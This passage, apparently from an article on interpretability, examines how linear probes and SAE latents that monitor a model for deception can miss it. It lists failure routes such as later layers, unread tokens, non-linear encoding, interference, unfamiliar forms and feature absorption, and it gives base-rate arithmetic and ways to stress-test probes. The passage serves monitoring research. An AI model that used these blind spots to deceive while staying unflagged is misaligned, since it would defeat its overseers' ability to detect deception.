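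These successes don't contradict Smith, who accepts that models represent many concepts as directions. They give researchers good reason to look for a direction when they want to detect or change a particular behaviour, but they don't justify concluding that a model lacks a behaviour just because nobody has found a direction for it.

### What a silent probe shows

Suppose a company monitors a model for deception with a linear probe, which raises an alarm when its reading passes a threshold. A low reading shows only that the activation vector has little of whatever the probe measures, at the layer and tokens where the probe is applied. There are several ways in which the model could still be deceiving someone:

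- It may form the concept in a later layer, or hold it at a token that the probe doesn't read.
- It may hold the concept in a non-linear form.
- Other active features may interfere and push the reading below the threshold.
- The deception may take a form that was missing from the probe's training data, as French was for the "living room" latent.
- It may come from the way the model processes the text, without any explicit representation of deceiving.

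A monitor that uses a single SAE latent can also fail because of absorption. A general latent for deception could fail to fire on a particular kind of deception because a more specific latent fires instead. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on latents to classify deception or bias. If researchers can name the behaviour and collect examples, a supervised probe is usually the better choice. SAEs can help researchers find behaviours that nobody had thought to monitor.

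The absence of a flag is still useful evidence that an answer is honest if researchers know how often the probe misses deception. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 95 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones. The chance that an unflagged answer is deceptive is then about 1 in 20,000. But if the probe always misses an unfamiliar kind of deception that makes up a tenth of deceptive answers, and flags 95 percent of the rest, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. Testing the probe on more examples of familiar deception wouldn't reveal these misses.

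An alarm isn't proof of deception either. With the original figures, only about 9 percent of flagged answers are deceptive, because honest answers are much more common.

Researchers can test the probe on new languages, subjects and methods of deception to find cases it misses. They can compare it with probes at other layers and with non-linear probes, using controls to check that those probes aren't computing the answer themselves. Researchers can also remove the probe's direction from the model's activations. If the model still deceives people, it has another way to produce the behaviour, which the probe may not detect.
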